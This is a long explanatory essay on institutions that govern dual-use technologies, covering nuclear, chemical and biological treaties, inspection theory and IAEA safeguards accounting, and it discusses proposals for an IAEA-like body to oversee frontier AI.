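# Institutions for governing dangerous technologies: what makes them effective and how they can guard against siloed development

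## What are these institutions for, and what is siloed development?

Many powerful technologies can serve peaceful or harmful purposes with much the same equipment. A nuclear reactor produces electricity, but its spent fuel contains plutonium that a state can use in a bomb. A fermentation tank can grow vaccine cultures or anthrax. Specialists call these technologies dual-use, and since the 1940s governments have set up various national and international bodies to oversee them. National regulators license nuclear plants or chemical works. International bodies include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons ban that took effect in 1997.

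A governance institution does some or all of five jobs. It sets rules, collects information on what people are doing with the technology, checks whether they are following the rules, spreads knowledge about safe handling, and responds when somebody breaks a rule. Collecting information and checking are separate jobs. An institution can learn about a government's laboratories from an annual report the government submits, but checking requires someone independent to go and look.

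Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five security agreements. Leaving aside the START treaties, which covered only American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the jobs fall out like this:

| Agreement | Rules | Seeing | Checking | Spreading knowledge | Responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the IAEA | No further nuclear-armed states | States declare material and sites | IAEA inspections | Help with civilian nuclear energy | Report to the UN Security Council |
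| Chemical Weapons Convention, with the OPCW | No chemical weapons | States declare stocks and plants | Routine and short-notice inspections | Training in chemical safety | Suspend a member's rights, recommend sanctions, refer to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No biological weapons | Annual reports by states | None | Expert meetings | Mainly consultation between members |
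| Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use exports | Agreed lists of goods to control | Members exchange data on sales and refused licences | None | Best-practice documents | None, and members cannot expel one another |

A single body rarely does all the work of governing a dangerous technology. In the nuclear case, a treaty sets out what states have promised and the IAEA verifies that they comply, a division that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats as a model for AI. A third body, the Security Council, handles punishment. A case can stall whenever one body has to hand it to another.

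### A regulator and an international agency

A power reactor in a country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons can run only if the national regulator (the equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) allows it. The regulator issues a licence with conditions, sends its own inspectors, and can fine the operator or order a shutdown, all without needing the operator's consent.

IAEA inspectors visit the same plant, but they check whether nuclear material has been diverted. They can't fine anyone or rule on whether the cooling pumps are good enough. They are there because the government consented. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that states accept inspection in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. If the inspectors find something wrong, they report it to a board of 35 member states, which can refer the matter to the Security Council.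 The Council can impose sanctions or turn to military action. Wasil and colleagues stress that the IAEA itself only supplies information.

A regulator has power over companies because a state backs it. A power company, for example, can't leave its regulator's authority without closing its plant. An international agency has only the power that states give it, and they can take it back. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) lists among the regime's weaknesses.

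People have proposed both models for AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an equivalent of the IAEA, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). There are also designs in between. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contrasts a body that would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to police its own companies, with one that would monitor individual firms and computing clusters and perhaps inspect them. The certifying body would require much less of states, but it would depend on national regulators being competent and honest.

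### Three ways to build in a silo

Siloed development means building a powerful technology inside a closed group, so that the people who could check, correct or stop it do not know enough to act. A company can keep a formula secret from its competitors without being siloed, as long as it shows the formula to an inspector. Even a famous project is siloed if outsiders know little more than that it exists.

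Two of the three main forms of siloed development are secret state programmes and private teams working outside the rules. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a vast covert weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. Wasil and colleagues put its staff at more than 50,000. A private team might be a company, a sect or a few people with a laboratory who never apply for a licence. Treaties bind states, so such a team has no treaty obligations, and the authorities have to distinguish it from the many lawful users of the same equipment.

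The remaining form is the closed group inside a known and lawful organisation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs inside the US government, is the classic case, and a small team at an AI company working with an unreleased model could become another. Everyone knows where the organisation is, but outsiders, and often most of its own staff, don't know what the group has built or how risky its members think it is.

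Different forms of siloed development need different remedies. Satellite photographs may help to find a hidden enrichment plant, but they can't show what a closed team is doing inside a well-known headquarters. A worried employee or an outside assessor with access to the building will be better able to reveal that.

### Compartmentalisation and legitimate secrecy

Closed groups usually work by compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires. This protects security because one spy or careless employee can give away only one piece. But a worker who sees only one piece can't judge what the project is for, or notice that two safe-looking components are dangerous together. Only a few people at the top can see the whole project, and they tend to be the most committed to it.

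Secrecy may also be bad at keeping ideas from rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them consider how well secrecy works. Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and he expects that key ideas would leak from an equally guarded AI project at a similar rate. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. If they are right, a closed project may keep information from regulators, who mostly won't spy on it, without stopping a determined rival from stealing it.

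Some secrecy is still justified. Bomb designs should not be published. Chemical and drug companies have trade secrets that inspectors could pass to a competitor. AI developers guard their model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who has a model can cheaply remove its safety guardrails by training it a little further on dangerous data. An inspector who took a copy would therefore add to the danger that inspections are meant to reduce.

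An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. This is the transparency-security trade-off. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues report that it objected both to the risk to proprietary information and to the possibility that a cheat could still, in the American ambassador's words, "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The same inspection can be too intrusive in what it exposes and not intrusive enough to catch cheating, though these objections may also have been partly an excuse.

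From the outside, a laboratory protecting a vaccine recipe looks much like one hiding a weapon, and staff at both will give the same reason for restricting access.

### How to tell whether an institution works

Four questions are useful for comparing such different institutions: who is covered, how likely a violation is to be discovered and how early, whether anyone acts on it, and whether the overseer stays independent.

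Coverage is the part of an institution's effectiveness that is easiest to count and to overrate. By 2024 the Biological Weapons Convention had 187 member states, nearly as many as the 193 in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but unlike the OPCW it had no inspectors.

Detection should be judged by how early a violation is found as well as whether it is found, because discovering a plan is a different sort of success from discovering a stockpile. Biopreparat had run for 16 years when the first of its scientists to defect reached Britain in 1989. Inspectors also rarely detect violations alone. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a preprint that is sketchy on the history but right on this point, says that the discovery of covert nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It would be a mistake to credit an agency with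 detecting every violation that comes to light during its lifetime, or to judge it as though it worked alone.

Enforcement often fails even when the facts are clear. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 over its chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stronger measures with its vetoes in the Security Council.

These three tests multiply, which is why a weak link does so much damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules bind nine in ten of the relevant builders, that overseers would catch half of the violations among them, and that governments act on one proven case in five. A violator then faces consequences about 9% of the time. Signing up the last tenth of builders raises this to 10%. Acting on every proven case raises it to 45%. (The sum assumes that cheats are spread evenly. In practice the holdouts may be the likeliest to cheat, and then coverage matters a good deal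 more.)

Independence affects whether the other three can be trusted. The familiar danger for national regulators is regulatory capture, where they come to serve the industry they oversee. International bodies face a similar danger because the states they scrutinize also sit on their governing boards. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, decides everything by consensus, and Russia has used its seat to hold up changes to the control lists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that in the nuclear system, the five permanent members of the Security Council keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to others. States without nuclear weapons have consistently objected to this.

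### Frontier AI and the nuclear comparison

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems. Some researchers reserve the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and it comes from specialised chips. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, often before or without public release. A model may write code and run experiments for its developer before anyone outside has tested it, and a rule that applies only from public release would not cover this use.

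The nuclear comparison is now common in diplomacy. Altman said in February 2026 that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico he would personally prefer a new UN body resembling the IAEA, according to a South Korean report, SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*. In November, Guterres asked for a global framework within twelve months, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

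Of the five jobs, the September proposal is strong on rules and checking but weak on response, because it would convene states rather than penalise them. It is also not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, so the proposal's coverage initially lacks the two countries that matter most, the United States and China.

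Critics think comparing AI to nuclear power is a mistake. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear power has clear lines between peaceful and military use, while AI does not. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but an AI system that helps chemists design drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. Models are also software, so they are easy to copy once released, and private firms build most of them. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

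*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers, adds that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases incrementally. It also argues that no input to AI is as controllable as enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, and a few firms dominate their supply, but smuggling and more efficient algorithms make controls on them less effective. Klyman and Piliero, who also criticize the nuclear analogy, disagree. They think that governments can control compute, and that dependence on scarce physical inputs is the one important similarity between the two technologies.

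Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that both sides rely on too tidy a picture of nuclear history. She writes that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay, and that states drew it through long political and technical bargaining. The shock of Hiroshima didn't produce quick agreement either. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to appear, and several people involved at the start believed they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading. Her reply makes the "hard lines" objection much weaker, but it doesn't address the problem that files are easier to copy than nuclear material.

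Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list between AI and nuclear technology, including AI's speed, its private ownership and the lack of agreement about its risks. She reports that many of the researchers she reviewed also reject copying any single institution, including the IAEA. But she argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies aren't alike. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help describe rivalry between states and identify exactly where AI rivalry differs. Nuclear history also offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control that the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And because governments once seriously discussed handing their most dangerous technology to an international body, equally drastic ideas are easier to discuss now.

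Her sample is biased toward that conclusion. It included only works that drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and it excluded articles that attacked the comparison without working through any nuclear history. The 43 works that qualified were therefore likely to find the comparison useful. The argument about warnings still holds, because nuclear conditions were easier, with heavy, traceable material and few builders, and a scheme that failed under them deserves suspicion when proposed for software.

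## Do such institutions work, and why are strong ones rare?

Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

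The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the uncertainty around the estimate). A z-statistic grows with sample size as well as effect size, so it is a better guide to whether a treaty had an effect than to how large the effect was.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their members intended. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security, the team found no measurable effect overall. A few seem to have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman point to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour. They suspect that repressive governments sign such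 treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, the team also looked at four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results. The team had planned this comparison in advance, in the review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But the result doesn't prove that penalties cause compliance, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. Poirier and Hoffman also report larger effects when studies measured them from the signing of a treaty than from its later entry into force. That is hard to explain if penalties cause the effects, because none apply yet at signing.

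The lack of any visible benefit from oversight and transparency casts doubt on how much inspectors can achieve. Catching violators may do little good when nobody acts on the discovery. The terms may also cover very different arrangements, since "oversight" can mean a committee reading governments' reports on their own prisons or an inspector weighing plutonium.

The evidence on security treaties is also limited. The 82 studies cover six policy areas, an average of fewer than 14 each, and Poirier and Hoffman concede that researchers have not studied many treaties outside trade rigorously enough to show a benefit. Weapons programmes are also rare. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, so a treaty could have stopped two or three others without producing a clear statistical effect. The review is a good reason to distrust treaties without enforcement mechanisms, but it can't show whether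 nuclear inspections work.

### Would the members have behaved anyway?

A state with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by promising not to build them. If such states are the ones that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty will appear to work even if it has no effect. This selection problem can also make the treaty look less effective than it is, when suspicious neighbours press a likely cheat into joining and that state's behaviour then counts against the treaty.

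In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the problem by using each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments. They then compared members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with non-members of similar willingness. States that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes two explanations from their work. The treaty gives states better information about one another, which makes cheating riskier, and domestic politics helps hold governments to their promises.

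The same piece sets out the optimists' case that only North Korea has left the treaty in fifty years, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to its inspections. This is true but narrow, because Iraq was a member when it came close to a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left before its first test.

Its sequel, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary, and examines whether statistics can settle the question. There are good reasons to doubt that they can. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, so the comparison depends on a few holdouts such as India, Israel and Pakistan, and on the years before other states joined. A government's general attitude to treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it wants nuclear weapons. While promoting the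 treaty, the United States also offered its allies protection and threatened to withdraw it, which makes the treaty's own effect hard to isolate. The treaty may also restrain non-members, if a country holds back because its neighbour has joined, in which case comparing members with non-members understates the effect. The treaty probably helps, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Why the ozone treaty was easier

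The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of an environmental treaty that worked. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state eventually joined, and members have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals it originally listed.

The Montreal Protocol's rules gave states reasons to join and to stay. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Poorer members got extra time to phase out the chemicals, and from the early 1990s a fund financed by richer members paid for them to switch to substitutes. The first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but members could tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, without waiting for each parliament to ratify a new treaty.

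Ozone depletion was also an unusually manageable problem. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the leading ones could develop and sell substitutes. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, calls problems "benign" when states want the same thing, and reports that some analysts consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community.

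Weapons are much harder to govern than CFCs because a state that cheats on a weapons ban may win a war, while a factory owner who cheats on CFCs only makes some money. Illegal production of one of the gases, CFC-11, did later reappear, but it threatened no government's survival. Weapons that deter attack also have no commercial substitute. The trade restrictions and the fund might work for other technologies, since states and companies can be shut out of markets or paid to cooperate, but they cannot create the common interest that made the CFC agreement attractive.

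### The limits of inspection

Arms races cost both sides money they could save by agreeing to stop. They are usually thought not to agree because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect. They try to explain why states refuse inspections.

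Their model has two states. B could arm in secret, and A could respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms in their other disputes. Both can gain because neither pays for weapons or conflict. Call the total saving S. In each period B can try to cheat, at a cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt doesn't succeed at once, A detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. Leaving out the small discount the model applies to future gains, a deal can hold B to its promise when

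[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses that reward by cheating. B loses it if A catches the attempt, or if B succeeds and its new weapons become known. With invented values of S = 2, G = 8, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, A needs at least a 28% chance of detecting the attempt in each period. If B learns to arm twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, and the other values stay the same, that minimum rises to 69%.

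A deal is therefore possible only if A can detect cheating well enough. Sometimes spies and satellites are sufficient, and when they aren't, B has to admit inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, B could always give them enough access. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then be possible however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, B would be in the same position after breaking the deal as if it had never signed, so A would lose nothing by trying.

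In practice, inspectors learn much more than whether B is complying. They may see how well a base is defended or how few shells it has in store. As B reveals more, A's prospects in a war improve, until A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This limits how much B can safely reveal. The transparency-security trade-off is most severe when A needs to see more than that limit to verify compliance, because then no inspection scheme can satisfy both governments.

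Inspectors need more access when the banned work is small, quick or easy to disguise, and a state can safely allow less access when the same site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans. Verifying a ban on producing bomb material would mean inspecting a few large, slow plants, while verifying a ban on turning existing material into weapons would mean searching many military bases for work that can pass as ordinary explosives testing.

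History supports the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because ships that took years to build were hard to hide from spies. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen this, it would have doubted Britain's promise to protect it against Germany.

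In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for hiding the programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between transparency and security, Iraq would have let the inspectors in and the 2003 war would not have happened. That goes further than their evidence, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a US government already trying to overthrow Saddam might not have been satisfied with a clean report.

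Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 relied on narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the chance of detection good enough. A neutral inspector that reports only whether a state is complying could also help if both sides trust it, though many governments might not after what happened in Iraq.

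Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases matter, but not that the trade-off caused that spending. Their model also assumes that A punishes any cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, even excellent inspections won't deter cheating. The institute also doubts that hostile states will ever limit the weapons they value most. The 1987 treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles late in the Cold War, is evidence against the broadest form of that claim. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty from domestic political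 change can help rivals reach agreements.

### When peaceful and military work look alike

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use doesn't indicate how hard it will be to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second, which they call integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections of a more widely used technology may expose more unrelated secrets.

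They sorted 24 weapons technologies by these properties, splitting some by period to make 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits agreed | Warships and aircraft: some limits, checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

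Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because reactors and enrichment plants are usually separate from other facilities, so inspectors can learn about a country's ability to build a bomb but very little about its tanks. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear plants, yet it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow.

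The classification involves judgement because the same history can support different readings. The superpowers failed to agree a freeze on missiles in 1964 but limited them in the early 1970s without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets. Soviet space launchers and missiles had once shared boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles sat in silos and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The better satellites and the changes in the rockets probably both helped.

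Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone because the signs of its purpose are hidden in software and it will have uses everywhere. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, but admit that states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. Their data give this forecast limited support because they exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much of AI belongs in that group. They also write about limits between rival militaries, which are harder to agree on than safety rules that a government imposes on its own companies.

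### The biological inspection protocol of 2001

*The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2025) recounts how the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still had no inspectors, agreed in September 1994 to negotiate a way to strengthen it. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, ask for further visits to clear up doubts, and carry out challenge investigations in the most serious cases.

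More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states spoke in favour of finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it even with changes (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001).

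Mahley mainly argued that biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable chemical plants, so inspectors can list them and treat any unlisted plant as suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of such facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random selection of facilities, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

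He also argued that the visits would do harm. A drug company's production layout or total capacity can reveal commercial secrets, and a company that hid them might invite false accusations. Declaring all American research on defences against biological weapons would expose sensitive work, but exempting some of it would give cheats the same exemption. Mahley also objected that some countries wanted to use the protocol to dismantle export controls on dual-use equipment.

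Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* answered most of these points shortly before the speech, when the American objections were already known. She argued that the protocol was meant to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could follow up, and that nobody had promised it would catch every cheat. Mahley himself had told Congress in 2000 that the United States wanted greater transparency and had never expected full verification. Rosenberg also cited Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, who thought a cheat would prefer to hide inside a commercial plant. If that plant had to be declared and might receive visitors, the cheat would have to build a secret site instead and take the risks that involved.

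On secrecy, Rosenberg pointed to 12 trial visits reported by other countries, all of which found that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that hosts could protect confidential information. American drug factories already admitted more intrusive inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, and chemical weapons inspectors could enter many of the same sites. She also blamed the United States for the weaknesses it complained about, because its negotiators had demanded exemptions for defence laboratories, a ban on taking samples during visits, and host government control over where inspectors went.

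Rosenberg is more convincing about commercial secrets, because European drug companies, often branches of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. Mahley's point about numbers is stronger. Rosenberg's trials showed that a visit could work at a known site, but a competent cheat would not declare the site, and forcing cheats to hide their sites helps only if somebody can then find them.

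The episode fits Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone well, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's account less well. They assume that enough access will always reveal cheating, whereas Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful or complete information. If he was right, inspections could not have reached the floor even if no one had worried about secrets. But if Rosenberg was right that a modest chance of exposure would deter some cheats, the floor was much lower and a deal was possible.

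Politics may explain as much as either theory. Rosenberg thought that the Bush administration simply disliked arms treaties. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme and so the most to expose, but experienced Americans disagreed about whether that justified rejecting the protocol. At a congressional hearing two weeks earlier, one witness, Leonard, thought the protocol was imperfect but good for American security (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). American support might not have saved it anyway, since China, Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and Libya also had significant objections.

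The Acronym Institute recorded that the negotiating group broke up in August without even agreeing on a final report. Looking back in 2025, Dando and Whitby found it hard not to conclude that the two decades since had been wasted.

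## How do inspectors check what has been declared?

American negotiators rejected the biological inspection protocol in 2001 partly because they thought nobody could list the places worth inspecting. Nuclear inspectors start with a list, because a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare to the IAEA all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. The IAEA then checks that none of this material goes into weapons, using measures called safeguards.

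An imaginary plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. Cans of plutonium oxide powder come in, workers mix the powder with uranium oxide and press the mixture into pellets, and finished fuel goes out. The quantities below are also imaginary, but the rules come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

### The plant's books

Before any nuclear material arrives, the state has to give the IAEA a description of the plant, including its layout and the points where the operator will measure the material. Inspectors then visit to see whether the finished building matches the description. Once the plant is running, the state reports each month's receipts and shipments within 30 days of the month's end. The IAEA compares these with reports on the plants that sent or received the material, so a can that left one site and never reached the next appears as an unmatched shipment.

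From time to time the operator also counts and measures everything on site. The state reports the totals within 30 days, along with a figure for "material unaccounted for":

(opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 2,000 kg and shipped 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg. If the count comes to 594 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for. If the plant handled only whole, numbered items, such as finished fuel assemblies, any difference would point to a mistake or deliberate removal. Some difference is normal with powder, because every measurement has an error and some material stays in the equipment.

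Under international standards dating from the 1970s, the expected measurement uncertainty at a plutonium fuel plant is 0.5%, expressed as a standard deviation (a measure of the typical error). For 2,000 kg of plutonium that is 10 kg, so a 6 kg shortfall could easily be measurement error.

Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb. If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant with nothing missing would trigger it only 1% of the time, it would go off at a shortfall of about 23 kg. A state that secretly removed 8 kg would have roughly a 6% chance of triggering it. At a plant one-fifth the size, with the same percentage error, the chance would be about 95%. Bookkeeping is therefore least likely to detect a theft at the plants with the most plutonium, where a state could hide the loss within the measurement error without falsifying any records.

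Adding up the differences over several years helps inspectors detect repeated thefts, since random errors tend to cancel out and the thefts do not. But errors from a badly calibrated scale also accumulate, because they go in the same direction every time.

### Seals, cameras and visits

Inspectors use seals and cameras so they don't rely entirely on the arithmetic. After measuring a can, they may close it with a numbered seal, which shows whether somebody has opened the can but won't keep anyone out. Some seals are simple wire loops that inspectors remove and check at headquarters, while others send a signal through a fibre-optic loop and record every opening. Cameras watch storage rooms, and radiation detectors at doorways register material passing through.

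If the seal is intact, the earlier measurement still holds and nobody has to repeat it. If the seal is broken or the camera record has a gap, the IAEA measures the material again, since either can happen by accident and isn't treated as proof of theft. Where remeasuring would be difficult, inspectors normally use two such devices in case one fails.

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plutonium plant, and a week's notice for most less sensitive plants. It can make some of these inspections without warning. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count containers, weigh some of them and measure their radiation. They also send samples to the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria.

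These measurements guard against a different kind of cheating, in which the operator takes powder from a can but leaves it recorded as full. The books still balance, so inspectors will find the theft only if they measure that can. An operator might also borrow material from another plant for the day of the visit, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once.

On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points", chosen to give them the information they need. At plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges, they can enter the halls containing the machines at short notice, but only a limited number of times, because the machines' designs are secret. This compromise between transparency and security works because the inspectors know what they are looking for and roughly where it should be.

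### What the IAEA concludes

The IAEA usually sends the state a preliminary statement within 60 days of an inspection. A later statement gives the amount of material unaccounted for, as verified by the agency. If the inspectors can't explain a significant shortfall, they classify it as a possible anomaly, and they may also classify a refusal of access this way. Once a year the agency draws a conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement and reports it to the agency's board.

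These conclusions vary in scope. The strongest is that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The IAEA can draw it only if the state has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For India, Israel and Pakistan, the conclusion for 2024 covered only the items under safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it covered material in selected facilities.

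Even a perfect audit of the imaginary fuel plant would reveal nothing about a second plant that the state had not declared. The discovery of Iraq's undeclared sites made this limit clear.

### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for material lost during processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

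The agency also needs to know how quickly it must notice a theft. Its 2001 glossary set three timeliness goals, based on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
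| Plutonium oxide powder | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the conversion plant and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. This assumption is cautious, since a state that had not secretly made these preparations would take much longer.

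Even so, the IAEA's goals for timely detection are loosest for the most dangerous material. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished weapon parts about three weeks before a check one month later. The goal for spent fuel is much closer to the time needed to convert it into weapon parts. With monthly checks on plutonium metal, detecting the removal in time would depend on cameras and seals raising an earlier alarm, or on the state being less prepared than the IAEA assumes.

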